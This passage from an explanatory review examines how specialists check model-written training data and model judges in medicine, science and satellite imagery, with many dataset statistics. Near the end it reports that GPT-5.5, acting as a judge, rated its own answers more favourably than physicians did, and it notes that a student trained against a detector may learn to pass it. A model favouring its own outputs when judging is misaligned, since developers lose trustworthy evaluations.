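The choice of judge can reverse the result. Apertus-70B's student won 28.9% of its comparisons against MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, and 71.7% with Nemotron-3.5. Qwen agreed more closely with the clinicians (a kappa of 0.553, against 0.451 for Nemotron), which is a good reason to trust it more here. A judge's general ability was a poor guide to its agreement with the clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.395, lower than any of the smaller open models.

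Only three of the 1,325 pairs included an answer from a MeditronFO student. The validation therefore mostly shows that the judges can rank other models, and the judges could make different errors on text in gpt-oss-120b's style.

### 160 physicians in two months

Another medical project, *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026), used far more expert time. It had 160 physicians from 14 specialties review Chinese multiple-choice questions with model-written reasoning. The project started with 362,130 candidates and kept 311,088.

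Their account of what happened in between doesn't add up as written. It states that 81% of the *retained* items needed no edits, 16% were revised and 3% were removed, but a removed item can't be among those retained. Elsewhere, the paper gives the size of the dataset as 320,710. Taking 3% away from that leaves almost exactly 311,088, so the percentages probably refer to the 320,710:

| Stage | Items |
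|---|---|
| Candidates | 362,130 |
| Lost before the detailed review | 41,420 |
| Removed in the detailed review | about 9,600 |
| Kept after revision | about 51,300 |
| Kept unchanged | about 259,800 |

On this reading, the project discarded 14% of the candidates and corrected another 14%. The discarded share is close to the 16.7% that MeditronFO's clinician rejected, although the languages, questions and standards differed.

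At least two clinicians approved every retained item, for a total of more than 622,000 approvals, or about 3,900 per physician. Over two months with 43 working days, each physician would have approved about 90 items a day. A physician reviewing for eight hours a day would have had about five minutes per item, and one reviewing for two hours after a hospital shift would have had 80 seconds. The paper doesn't report how many hours they spent reviewing, but 90% of the reviewers were residents, who usually have full-time clinical work.

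In 80 seconds, a physician can read a question and notice that two options are correct, that the dose of a common drug is wrong, or that the explanation contradicts the answer, but doesn't have time to look up a guideline. A reviewer who had learned an outdated metformin threshold would therefore approve it, even though one who knew the current threshold would correct it at once.

The physicians' scores are consistent with either very good data or a quick review. Only 0.44% of the scored items got the lowest mark for medical accuracy, and 96.4% got the highest for clinical value. For reasoning structure and completeness, the top mark in the scoring guide is 1. About 94% of items got that mark, and the 5% to 6% that scored 0 are the ones that fell short. Ding and colleagues treat both criteria as weak points because most items scored 1 and not 2. The paper doesn't report how often two reviewers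 agreed. Inserting a few hundred known errors into the reviewed items would have shown how many the physicians caught.

At least two clinicians closely reviewed each question that another model, DeepSeek-R1, failed to answer correctly in five attempts, which was 6.4% of the total. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but it directs the clinicians to questions where the models disagree. If DeepSeek-R1 shares a mistake with the model that wrote the question, it gives the same wrong answer on its first attempt and is marked correct, so the question is not selected for closer review.

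The student's gains can't be attributed to the physicians' corrections, because the team didn't train another student on the unreviewed items for comparison. Training on the reviewed data, together with separate safety and ethics data, raised the average exam score of the base model, Qwen3-32B, from 77.7% to 78.3%, and later reinforcement learning raised it to 79.6%. On the team's own safety test, the score rose from 65.3 to 81.3. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist also rated the student above five junior doctors for medication safety on 30 invented cases.

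### Where science datasets get their answers

The large science datasets depend more heavily on automatic checks. A Llama model wrote the 1.1 million questions in NaturalReasoning from web sources. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, criticise this earlier dataset because its reference answers come from the web, which now contains a lot of AI-written text. They took their own answers from about 12,800 university textbooks.

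Models performed every step of turning textbooks into training examples. Llama-3.3-70B extracted question-answer pairs from passages of about 4,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them with access to the source passage. Llama then removed about 5% of the pairs for contradictory reasoning or missing information. After duplicates and questions that overlapped with common tests were removed, 651,840 pairs remained, about two-thirds of them in mathematics.

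Fan and colleagues call these reference answers truthful, and a textbook is a better source than a model's memory. But DeepSeek rewrote the pairs extensively, so much of what the student model learns is DeepSeek's text. Student models averaged 58% on the researchers' tests when trained on the rewritten pairs and 13% when trained on the pairs before rewriting, because many extracted answers lacked the reasoning. DeepSeek may also fill a gap with something plausible if a textbook prints its solutions in a later chapter or the scanning software misreads an exponent. The researchers infer that the set contains few poor examples because training on all of it worked better than training on selected subsets. But those subsets were less than half the size of the full set, which could explain the result just as well.

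The full MegaScience collection adds 436,000 questions from NaturalReasoning, with new solutions by DeepSeek-V3, and 173,000 from another model-written set. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then combined MegaScience, NaturalReasoning and two other sets into Dr.SCI, which has about a million questions. A wrong answer on a web page can therefore pass through NaturalReasoning, MegaScience and Dr.SCI, and its appearance in all three is not evidence that anyone confirmed it.

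For the 545,000 open-ended questions in Dr.SCI, OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics with an average of 14.5 criteria. During training, a small judge model checks the student's answer against each criterion and against the reference answer. The reward is:

R = (w₀a + Σ wᵢcᵢ) / (w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

Here a is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion, and the w's are weights. Matching the reference has the largest weight, so a student can't score well with a thorough but wrong answer. This reward worked better than a judge's right-or-wrong verdict, which made the student worse. But if the reference is wrong, a student that answers correctly loses most of the reward.

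In *Logics-STEM*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) judged the reliability of model-written items by checking whether one model gave the same answer twice. They collected questions that their student model had answered incorrectly, retrieved related documents, and had DeepSeek-R1 write new questions with answers. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each new question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers were identical, the researchers counted the item as reliable. If they differed, the researchers took a majority vote over more attempts and kept the item as a hard example.

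This procedure added about 30,000 items to a main dataset of 7.2 million. Two matching answers make a random mistake less likely but don't rule out a systematic error, as with MeditronFO's filter. In the main dataset, a teacher whose answer doesn't match the reference gets one more try, and the example is kept even if that fails too. Xu and colleagues found that removing wrong answers lowered student models' scores. This may be because such a filter removes mostly difficult questions, and students can learn useful steps from the answers even when the conclusion is wrong.

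The projects differ most in what they do when a model repeatedly fails to reach the reference answer, which may happen because the question is hard or because the reference answer is wrong.

| Dataset | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| MeditronFO | The pipeline drops it after eight misses |
| SafeMed-R1 | Clinicians examine it after five misses |
| MegaScience | The pipeline drops very low-scoring questions, but only in the smallest of the three parts |
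| Dr.SCI | The pipeline keeps it as a hard question |
| Logics-STEM, main dataset | The teacher tries once more, and the question stays |

Only SafeMed-R1 checks whether the questions a model misses are hard or faulty. Dr.SCI goes furthest in treating them as hard. Its reinforcement learning starts with fairly easy questions, which a test model answered correctly in six or seven of eight attempts, and adds harder ones as the student improves. Questions with wrong reference answers will be grouped with the hardest ones. Chen and colleagues could have a chemist read a hundred questions that the test model missed in all eight attempts, to estimate roughly how many are hard and how many are faulty.

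None of MegaScience, Dr.SCI and Logics-STEM reports an expert check of the answers in its account of how the data was built. Fan and colleagues describe their textbook pipeline as fully automated, and Xu and colleagues state that no person annotated their 30,000 new items. The three projects offer evidence that student models score higher after training, but no estimate by scientists of how many answers are wrong.

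### What specialists notice in scientific answers

A small test from materials science illustrates what such an estimate might contain. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Materials Synthesis*, Yanguas-Gil and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer open-ended questions about atomic layer deposition, a method of growing very thin films by exposing a surface to alternating gases. Experts in the method scored each answer from 1 to 5.

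Overall quality averaged 3.7, which the researchers compare to a passing grade. But 36% of the questions received at least one below-average score, and the experts found at least five suspected hallucinations. Accuracy was related to how specific a question was, while overall quality and relevance were related to how difficult it was. An audit that samples mostly general questions could therefore miss errors about particular materials and reactions. GPT-4o is now an old model and current teachers would probably score higher, so the study's method is more useful than its scores.

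### Expert-written answers can be wrong too

Datasets written by experts instead of models can also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, written mostly by academics and other specialists. In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, examined the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions and concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. For example, the answer given to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and it may not be a gas.

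Humanity's Last Exam then reported its own expert review, which estimated the problem at about 18%. The two figures measure different things. FutureHouse used an AI agent to search the literature, followed by human reviewers, and counted answers that conflicted with published findings. The exam's own review counted how often experts disagreed with the answer, and its sample also included health questions. These counts can differ because most experts may still defend an answer that a paper contradicts, or may accept it because they don't know the paper. Even the lower figure is high for an answer key, and is similar to the share of items that MeditronFO's clinician rejected.

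Much of the problem probably comes from how the organisers selected questions. They accepted only questions that leading models failed, and models almost always fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and the roughly 13,000 that the models failed went on to human review. If 3% of the 70,000 had a wrong key, that would be 2,100 questions, and nearly all of them would be among the 13,000, making up about 16% of that group. The reviewers could have removed them, but they did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

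FutureHouse later published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions whose answers its reviewers could support. In 2026, a separate project, *HLE-Verified*, used experts and models to review all 2,500 questions. It accepted roughly a quarter as they were, revised more than 1,100 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revisions covered questions and worked solutions as well as final answers, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

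## What experts find in model-written descriptions of satellite images

General-purpose models are trained on a great deal of medical text, so most of their medical mistakes are gaps in otherwise broad knowledge. Their knowledge of satellite images is much more limited. Li, Ding and Elhoseiny (2024) point out in *VRSBench* that such models learn mostly from internet pictures. Satellite and aerial images are taken from above, and some of the objects in them are only about ten pixels across.

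Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission with freely available images, has a resolution of 10 metres per pixel at best. A football pitch is about ten pixels long, and a car is smaller than a pixel. Sentinel-2 also records up to 13 spectral bands, or ranges of wavelengths, while an ordinary photograph has only red, green and blue. Plants reflect near-infrared light strongly, so a band in that range helps to tell them from other green surfaces. Radar satellites record the echoes of their own microwave pulses, which depend on the roughness and moisture of the ground rather than its colour. General models usually accept only three colour channels, so developers discard the rest before giving the image to the teacher.

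Even missing colour can cause errors. In an example from *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model mistook a greyscale image for a colour one and then reported ten buildings where there was farmland.

### A million captions from three colour channels

For *Beyond the Visible*, Marimo, Blumenstiel and colleagues (2025) had a general-purpose teacher model, Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, describe about a million Sentinel-2 images. They gave it only the visible colours. The resulting dataset, Llama3-SSL4EO-S12, covers 244,000 places, mostly around cities, in four seasons, with each image about 2.6 km across. They chose this teacher because its captions were closer in wording to human ones than those of two other models, one of which had been fine-tuned on satellite and aerial images.

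The teacher also received a list of features from Overture Maps, an open map database, along with the names of places in the image. Without the names, it called most universities Harvard or Berkeley. A satellite image doesn't show what a university is called, so the teacher presumably used names that were common in its training text. The map helped with this systematic error by supplying the names.

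The map could also introduce mistakes. The researchers told the teacher in the prompt not to imagine any water, because the list would always include water if there was any. But they had removed all features smaller than 2,500 square metres, so a teacher that followed the instruction would leave out a small pond. A map also can't show whether a seasonal river was dry on the day the satellite passed over.

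Experts reviewed a random sample of about 1,300 captions and found two thirds of them free of hallucinations. Most of the others had one, such as land in a picture of open ocean, an invented building, or a wrong count. The experts also judged that more than 85% of the captions mentioned most of the relevant features. The sample's margin of error is under three percentage points, so roughly 325,000 captions in the full dataset probably contain a hallucination.

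The student was a CLIP model, which scores how well an image and a text match. To classify an image, it compares the image with phrases such as "a satellite photo of a forest" and picks the best match. Marimo and colleagues trained one version on the visible bands and another on ten bands, using the same captions for both. They tested both versions on datasets labeled by humans.

| Test | Before training | Visible bands only | Ten bands |
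|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (land use) | 39.4% | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| BigEarthNet (land use, several labels per image) | 54.3% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| METER-ML (sources of methane) | 38.5% | 38.7% | 48.1% |
| Average | 44.06% | 48.98% | 58.54% |

About two thirds of the average gain came from bands that were not in the teacher's input. The student can learn to use these bands because it can connect the teacher's captions with images that include them. If captions that mention forest tend to accompany images that are bright in near-infrared, the student can use the infrared to recognise a forest whose visible colours are ambiguous.

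However, the student can't learn distinctions that are missing from the captions. If two crops look alike in visible light and the map doesn't distinguish them, the teacher will describe both the same way. This may be why the ten-band student still confused annual with permanent crops on EuroSAT. With visible bands only, nearly all the improvement was on EuroSAT, so the captions seem to have taught that student little that helped on the other two tests.

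### Why a student can learn from partly wrong captions

The training method explains how the student could improve when a third of its captions contained errors. In each step, the student received 1,200 images with their captions and had to match them up. If s(i, j) is its score for image i and caption j, the probability that it gives to the right caption for image i is:

p = exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j))

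Training raises the probability of finding the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. This can work even if a caption gets some details wrong, as long as it fits its own image better than the other 1,199 captions do.

Suppose that unrelated captions score 0 and that each correctly named feature adds 2.5. A caption with four correct features scores 10, and the student picks it with a probability of 95%. If one of the four is imaginary and adds nothing, the probability falls to 60%, still far above the 0.08% expected from guessing, because the three correct features are enough to identify the image. If the teacher invents bridges in harbours, suburbs and fields alike, the student finds no consistent visual pattern to link to the invented bridges.

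The student would learn systematic errors, however, because the matching task rewards consistent names whether or not they are right. If the teacher called every large group of greenhouses a solar farm, that phrase would pick out those images just as well as the correct name would.

Marimo and colleagues conclude that models can learn from the correct parts of the captions despite the hallucinations, and their results support this. But they didn't train a student on corrected captions for the same images, so nobody knows how much the errors lowered the student's scores. A student with clean captions might have averaged 59% or 70%. The tests cover broad categories such as forest or industrial land, so they would also miss some of the damage. A student that had learned to see bridges where there are none might lose hardly any points.

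### Checking every image

VRSBench gives an idea of how much work it takes to produce clean descriptions. GPT-4V wrote captions, descriptions of single objects, and questions with answers for 29,614 satellite and aerial images, working from existing object labels as the teacher model did for Earth-OneVision. Experts wrote guidelines for the annotators, who had to delete anything uncertain or irrelevant, check that each object description fitted only one object, and drop questions that gave away their own answers.

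The annotators then checked every image, which took 1,004 hours and cost about $6,200, or about $6 an hour. Specialists usually charge far more. The experts' knowledge influenced the data mainly through the guidelines.

The annotators had about two minutes per image, or about 12 seconds for each of the four caption sentences, two object descriptions and four questions that came with an average image. That is enough time to notice a ship on the wrong side of a harbour, but may not be enough to count the vehicles in a crowded car park. A check like this corrects errors but doesn't measure how many remain. Li and colleagues had 2,000 images checked a second time to find common discrepancies and improve the annotators' understanding of the task. Counting the remaining errors in a random sample of that size would also give a fairly precise error rate.

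At the same pace and price, checking the million captions in Llama3-SSL4EO-S12 would take about 32,500 hours and cost $205,000. Measuring the harm from wrong captions would cost much less. Developers could train one student on GPT-4V's drafts for VRSBench and another on the corrected versions, with the same images and settings. Any consistent difference between the students would come from the corrections.

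VRSBench also tests captioning, and its results depend on how the captions are scored. GPT-4V did best on one measure, but Li and colleagues say this is to be expected because GPT-4 computes the score. On a measure of wording shared with the reference captions, a much smaller model trained on VRSBench scored 48.1 and GPT-4V scored 37.2. Neither measure shows which model describes the images more accurately, since the smaller model had learned the style of the references.

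### Checking a sample

*VHM* (Pang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced VersaD, a dataset of 1.4 million images with detailed captions written by Gemini-Vision. The researchers inspected 315 of the captions by hand. Of the 2,002 sentences in those captions, 73% were accurate, 17% were partly accurate and 10% were completely wrong. Counting the correct details in the partly accurate sentences, the researchers put the overall accuracy at 82.3%.

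This figure can't be compared directly with the seemingly worse two thirds for Llama3-SSL4EO-S12, because it counts pieces of text rather than whole captions. VersaD's captions average 6.4 sentences, of which 1.7 contain an error. If the errors were spread at random, only about one caption in seven would be entirely correct. They probably cluster in difficult images, which would make the share of correct captions higher, but VersaD could easily have more captions with errors than Llama3-SSL4EO-S12 does.

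Pang and colleagues compared VersaD with SkyScript, a dataset of similar size whose captions are more accurate but much less detailed. They trained one student on each, then fine-tuned both students on the same additional data.

| | VersaD | SkyScript |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the captions | 82.3% | 96.1% |
| Student's score: classifying scenes | 84.8 | 80.2 |
| Student's score: answering questions | 81.2 | 83.3 |
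| Student's score: locating objects | 59.5 | 16.0 |
| Student's score: questions that include false premises | 78.6 | 65.4 |

They infer that rich detail can make up for errors. That may be true, but the two datasets also have different images, so the comparison can't separate the effects of detail and accuracy. The SkyScript student's score for locating objects is also surprisingly low, given that a student with no satellite pre-training scored 28.2 with a simpler design that was usually worse at this task. Training on SkyScript therefore seems to have done some harm, which makes VersaD's lead hard to interpret. A better test would be to train on part of VersaD with and without its wrong sentences.

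Pang and colleagues put most of their manual work into a smaller dataset of about 45,000 questions for the final stage of training. People checked every question and answer. Many of the questions ask about things that aren't in the image, such as the colour of a ship in a picture without ships. The general model LLaVA-1.5 handled 23% of these colour questions correctly, while VHM, the finished student, handled 93%. The test questions resembled the training questions, so VHM may do less well on other kinds of misleading questions. Still, a checked set about 3% the size of the unchecked one was enough to teach VHM to handle questions like these.

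### Checking names against a map

A map can replace some of the human checking. Anderson, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Dataset Generation for Remote Sensing*, gave GPT-4o a satellite image, its location and a picture of the same area from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. The model wrote captions for 83,412 images. A program then compared the proper names in a caption with those in the map data:

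hallucination rate = 1 − (names in the caption that are also in the map data) / (all names in the caption)

If a caption names five places and four of them are in the map data, its hallucination rate is 20%. This method is quick and needs no judge model, but it detects only named places that are missing from the map data. It misses an invented car park, which has no name, and a real school that the caption puts in the wrong corner of the image. It also counts a real school as a hallucination if volunteers haven't added it to the map.

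Vague captions also score well on this measure. Maps without text produced the lowest hallucination rate, but the captions were often generic and used more words that express uncertainty. Adding street names raised the rate more than adding landmarks did, probably because street names often run at an angle and are harder to read. Sharper maps lowered the rate. Anderson and colleagues chose sharp maps with landmarks but no street names. Marimo and colleagues had avoided the reading problem by giving their teacher the place names as text.

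Combining the answers to several prompts made no noticeable difference. Anderson and colleagues suspect that combining the answers kept the hallucinations because the model repeated the same ones, which would make them systematic errors.

### When the "expert" judges are models

RSHallu, a 2026 hallucination test, has 2,023 questions about satellite and aerial images, including misleading ones that three experts helped write. For each of seven models, experts scored 300 randomly chosen answers. An answer got 1 point if it was free of hallucinations, 0 if it clearly wasn't, and half a point if the expert couldn't tell, for instance because the image was too coarse.

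Zhou and colleagues compared these scores with those of two automatic judges. One was Qwen-VL-Max, a large general model that received the reference answers and reasoned step by step. The other was a small checker that worked without reference answers. The researchers fine-tuned it from Qwen2-VL on about 14,000 questions and answers that Qwen-VL-Max wrote, mostly from experts' captions. The table shows the share of answers that each judged free of hallucinations.

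| Model | Experts | Qwen-VL-Max | Small checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 69.0% | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| VHM | 68.3% | 60.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.8% | 70.4% | 87.4% |
| LHRS-Bot-Nova | 67.0% | 62.6% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53.2% | 50.1% | 70.8% |
| GeoChat | 44.2% | 40.4% | 68.6% |
| LHRS-Bot | 36.3% | 37.0% | 56.0% |

Qwen-VL-Max came fairly close to the experts' totals and separated the four strongest models from the three weakest. The small checker was far too lenient. It had been right 87% of the time on a test that Qwen-VL-Max wrote, so a developer with only that result would have trusted the checker too much.

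The checker's largest errors were on questions about the image itself, such as whether it was in colour and what its resolution was. On these questions, experts accepted 61% of Qwen2-VL's answers, while the checker accepted 98%. The experts probably saw only about twenty such answers per model, but the checker was too lenient on nearly all of the models. Satellite images differ most from ordinary photographs in properties like these.

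Both automatic judges also put Qwen2-VL first, while the experts scored the top four models within two points of one another. Qwen-VL-Max scored most models lower than the experts did, but it scored Qwen2-VL 2.6 points higher. It may favor a related model, or the difference could be chance, since the experts saw only a sample of the answers. A judge can also match the experts' total while making many mistakes, for example by wrongly accepting 30 answers and wrongly rejecting 30 others.

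Zhou and colleagues then had Qwen-VL-Max write 30,000 questions and answers intended to reduce hallucinations. A check of 100 found 86% of the answers correct. After training on them, Qwen2-VL's score rose from 70.4% to 77.3%, with Qwen-VL-Max also serving as the judge. The reference answers limit how far the judge can go wrong, but expert scores for a few hundred answers from before and after the training would be stronger evidence.

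In the other test, RSHBench, the "expert judges" are three general-purpose models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, had models answer 371 questions and explain their reasoning. The judges then checked whether the answer or the reasoning contained anything that the image didn't support. By majority vote, between 47% and 61% of the responses from eight models did. These rates aren't comparable with RSHallu's, because RSHBench counts a false statement in the reasoning even if the answer is right.

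People labelled 100 of the answers to validate the judges. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on 95%, Qwen3-Max on 75% and Gemini on 67%, for kappas of 0.89, 0.50 and 0.32. Liu and colleagues don't say whether these people were remote-sensing specialists. They also don't report how often the judges' majority vote, which decides the published rates, agreed with the human labels. Based on the three judges' figures, it could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, so GPT-5.2 alone may have been a better judge than the vote.

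The 100 answers may not be typical either. If GPT-5.2 differed from the human labels on 5 answers and Qwen3-Max on 25, the two judges must have differed from each other on at least 20 of the 100. On the full set, they differed on only 12% of answers. A larger human sample would show whether GPT-5.2 is this reliable.

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. With Gemini as the only judge, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 67% of its answers, the most of the eight models. The other two judges put its rate at about 49%, and the majority vote ranked it second best, just behind GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also tested a method that makes a model zoom in on the relevant part of an image before answering. This method lowered the hallucination rate by about 12 percentage points when GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Max was the judge, but barely changed it when Gemini was.

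Much of the same group then used verdicts of this kind for training. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), three judge models labelled answers from several other models, and their majority vote served as the reference for training a small hallucination detector. The detector then helped train a student model, FaithRS. 40% of the student's reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and another 40% on the detector's assessment of the reasoning and of how much a revision improved it.

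FaithRS gave more correct answers on average over four tests. The largest version's average rose from 68.9% to 72.2%, although its score on one test fell from 62.1% to 57.5%. Accuracy on these tests doesn't show whether the reasoning became more truthful. The detector found fewer hallucinations as training went on, but the student was being trained to pass that same detector. The detector will probably also learn any errors that the three judges share, and training will then not correct those errors in the student.

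### Running the code

Developers also use models to write programs that analyse satellite data, and a computer can check part of that work by running the code. *AutoGEEval* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,325 tests for Google Earth Engine, an online platform for such analysis, and each test covers one of the platform's functions. Qwen2.5-Max wrote the tests and the reference code, and five experienced geospatial programmers corrected them. The expected answers came from running the reference code.

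The model under test receives a description of the function and writes code for it. A program runs the code and compares the result with the expected answer, allowing small differences for images. This finds many typical mistakes, such as functions that don't exist, missing parameters and the wrong type of data. Earth Engine returns an error when code calls an invented function, whereas a judge model might accept it.

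GeoJSEval applies the same approach to JavaScript code. GeoAnalystBench compares a model's work with workflows that experts designed, so it can also assess the choice of method, though a different but equally good method may score badly.

Code can run without errors and still use an unsuitable method. Suppose a user asks for the area of a square forest near Helsinki that is 1 km on each side, or 100 hectares. The model's program converts the outline to Web Mercator, the map projection that most online maps use, and calculates the area on the flat map. At latitude φ, Web Mercator stretches lengths by about 1/cos φ and areas by about 1/cos² φ. Helsinki is at about 60° north, where the cosine is 0.5, so the program reports about 400 hectares.

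This program would pass a test that checks only whether the code runs, but fail one with the right expected answer. If the reference code also used Web Mercator, however, the expected answer would be 400 hectares, and a program that used a suitable equal-area projection would fail. Near Nairobi, at 1.3° south, the same mistake changes the area by only 0.05%, so the program might pass a test that allows small differences.

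AutoGEEval's tests rarely involve such a choice, because each one names the function and describes what it should do. Running the code can find broken programs without an expert, but someone still has to know that the projection matters and choose a test that shows its effect. A specialist could write one test using a forest of known area at 60° north. Developers could then run it on the teacher's code before any student trains on that code, and on every new student.

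## How often model judges agree with specialists

Developers can't test free text, such as dietary advice, by running it as they would a program that measures a forest, so they usually have a judge model score it. They justify this choice by showing that the judge agrees with specialists.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this agreement in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 instructions for dietetics and 25 for mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in each pair, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. When prompted to act as an expert in the field, it agreed 68% and 64% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. The dietitians agreed with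 one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

The gain from the expert prompt is equivalent to one instruction out of 25, so it could be due to chance. With the same prompt, agreement with the psychologists on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, but only about ten questions covered clarity.

The written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected that an answer about diabetes didn't warn of the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems like these and explained its choices mostly by repeating details from the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the specialists preferred explanations a client could follow.

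People without specialist training agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers tune models on the preferences of ordinary users. A developer who validated the judge against non-specialists would have overestimated how well it could replace a dietitian. All three models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges.

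### 149 physicians and 620 real questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent test. It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool for clinicians, in a single week in June 2026. OpenEvidence and three general models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered them. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 physicians rated which of two anonymous answers to a question from their own specialty was better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

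Physicians rated OpenEvidence best on all five criteria. On accuracy, its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. The three general models then judged the same pairs of answers.

Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how similarly judges and physicians ranked the four systems. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total of six pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The five criteria give 30 pairs in total, so each judge's published average also gives the number of pairs it ordered as the physicians did.

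| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| Panel of models | −0.07 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |

The paper reports that the judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system, but GPT-5.5 and the panel must each have ranked a different system first than the physicians did on at least one criterion. If two rankings of four systems have the same winner, they agree on at least three of the six pairs, so tau can't be negative.

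Tau is a coarse measure with so few systems, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes it by 0.33 on that criterion, even if the two are practically tied. On accuracy, the physicians' results for Claude and Gemini differed by less than one point, with a margin of error of about eight points on each. A judge that reversed them would score 0.33 lower without having made a demonstrable mistake. GPT-5.5's last place is much more certain, because its results were clearly below zero on all five criteria.

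GPT-5.5 rated its own answers far more favourably than the physicians did, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Hiding the systems' names doesn't prevent this self-preference, because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as correct and may also favour its own style. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. The study can't separate these explanations, but both are a problem for a developer who uses the teacher model as the judge, because a student model that has learned the teacher's claims and style may score well for resembling the teacher.

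The judges' scores also showed larger differences between the systems than the physicians' did. One likely reason is that a single model applies the same criteria every time. If 60% of physicians prefer system A and 40% prefer system B, A leads by 20 points. A judge whose criteria match the majority's could choose A every time, giving it a lead of 100 points. A large lead in a judge's scores is therefore weak evidence of a large difference in quality.

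The test may understate how well these models can judge, because the researchers set them to minimal reasoning and showed them the answers without citations.

OpenEvidence, whose product came first in the study, also supplied the questions, sent out the survey and paid the physicians. The authors have no affiliation with the company, and they fixed the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Only about 1% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the survey, and about half of the participants had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 34 points among users and 23 among non-users, so familiarity may explain some of the lead but probably not all of it. Feng and colleagues also cite a study in *Nature Medicine*, with 12 graders and questions from ChatGPT users, in which general models did better than specialised tools. If physicians partly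 rewarded a familiar style, some of the model judges' disagreements with them were not mistakes.

### Specialists' own disagreement as a ceiling

The physicians also often disagreed with one another. When two of them rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. Random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. A version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and only 0.09 on ease of verification. The physicians completed half of the comparisons in about two minutes or less, so haste may explain some of the disagreement.

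Disagreement among specialists limits how often even a perfect judge can agree with them. Suppose each question has two possible verdicts, and each specialist independently gives the better one with probability q. Two specialists then agree with probability:

q² + (1 − q)²

Suppose two specialists choosing between two verdicts are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. If they agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time. A judge that was always right would therefore agree with either specialist only about 85% of the time. To agree more often, it would have to share some of the specialists' mistakes.

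A judge can agree with specialists more often than they agree with one another. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader checked a model's answers to 159 clinical questions against 1,296 specific criteria. Its kappa with the majority of three physicians was 0.861, while individual physicians averaged 0.810 against their colleagues. According to the paper, this should not be treated as an advantage on the criteria about finding and applying evidence, because the physicians often disagreed on those.

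How closely a judge can agree with specialists depends on what it is judging. Physicians may agree almost perfectly that a dose is ten times too high, but hardly at all about which of two good answers is more useful. The clinicians who validated AutoMOOVE hardly agreed about safety. On questions like these, low agreement with specialists doesn't mean a judge is bad, but it can't show that the judge is good either.

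### The evidence in favour of judges

Many published studies report higher agreement than the OpenEvidence study. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges. In the 13 for which it compares raw agreement, judges and experts agreed on 66% to 96% of verdicts, with a median of 83%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that report it, with a median of 0.78.

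Judges did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In one study, a judge checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries and agreed with experts on 89% of them. Another judge reached 73% agreement on mental-health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective. Published figures probably overstate agreement somewhat, because a team whose judge disagreed badly with experts would be likely to change it before publishing.

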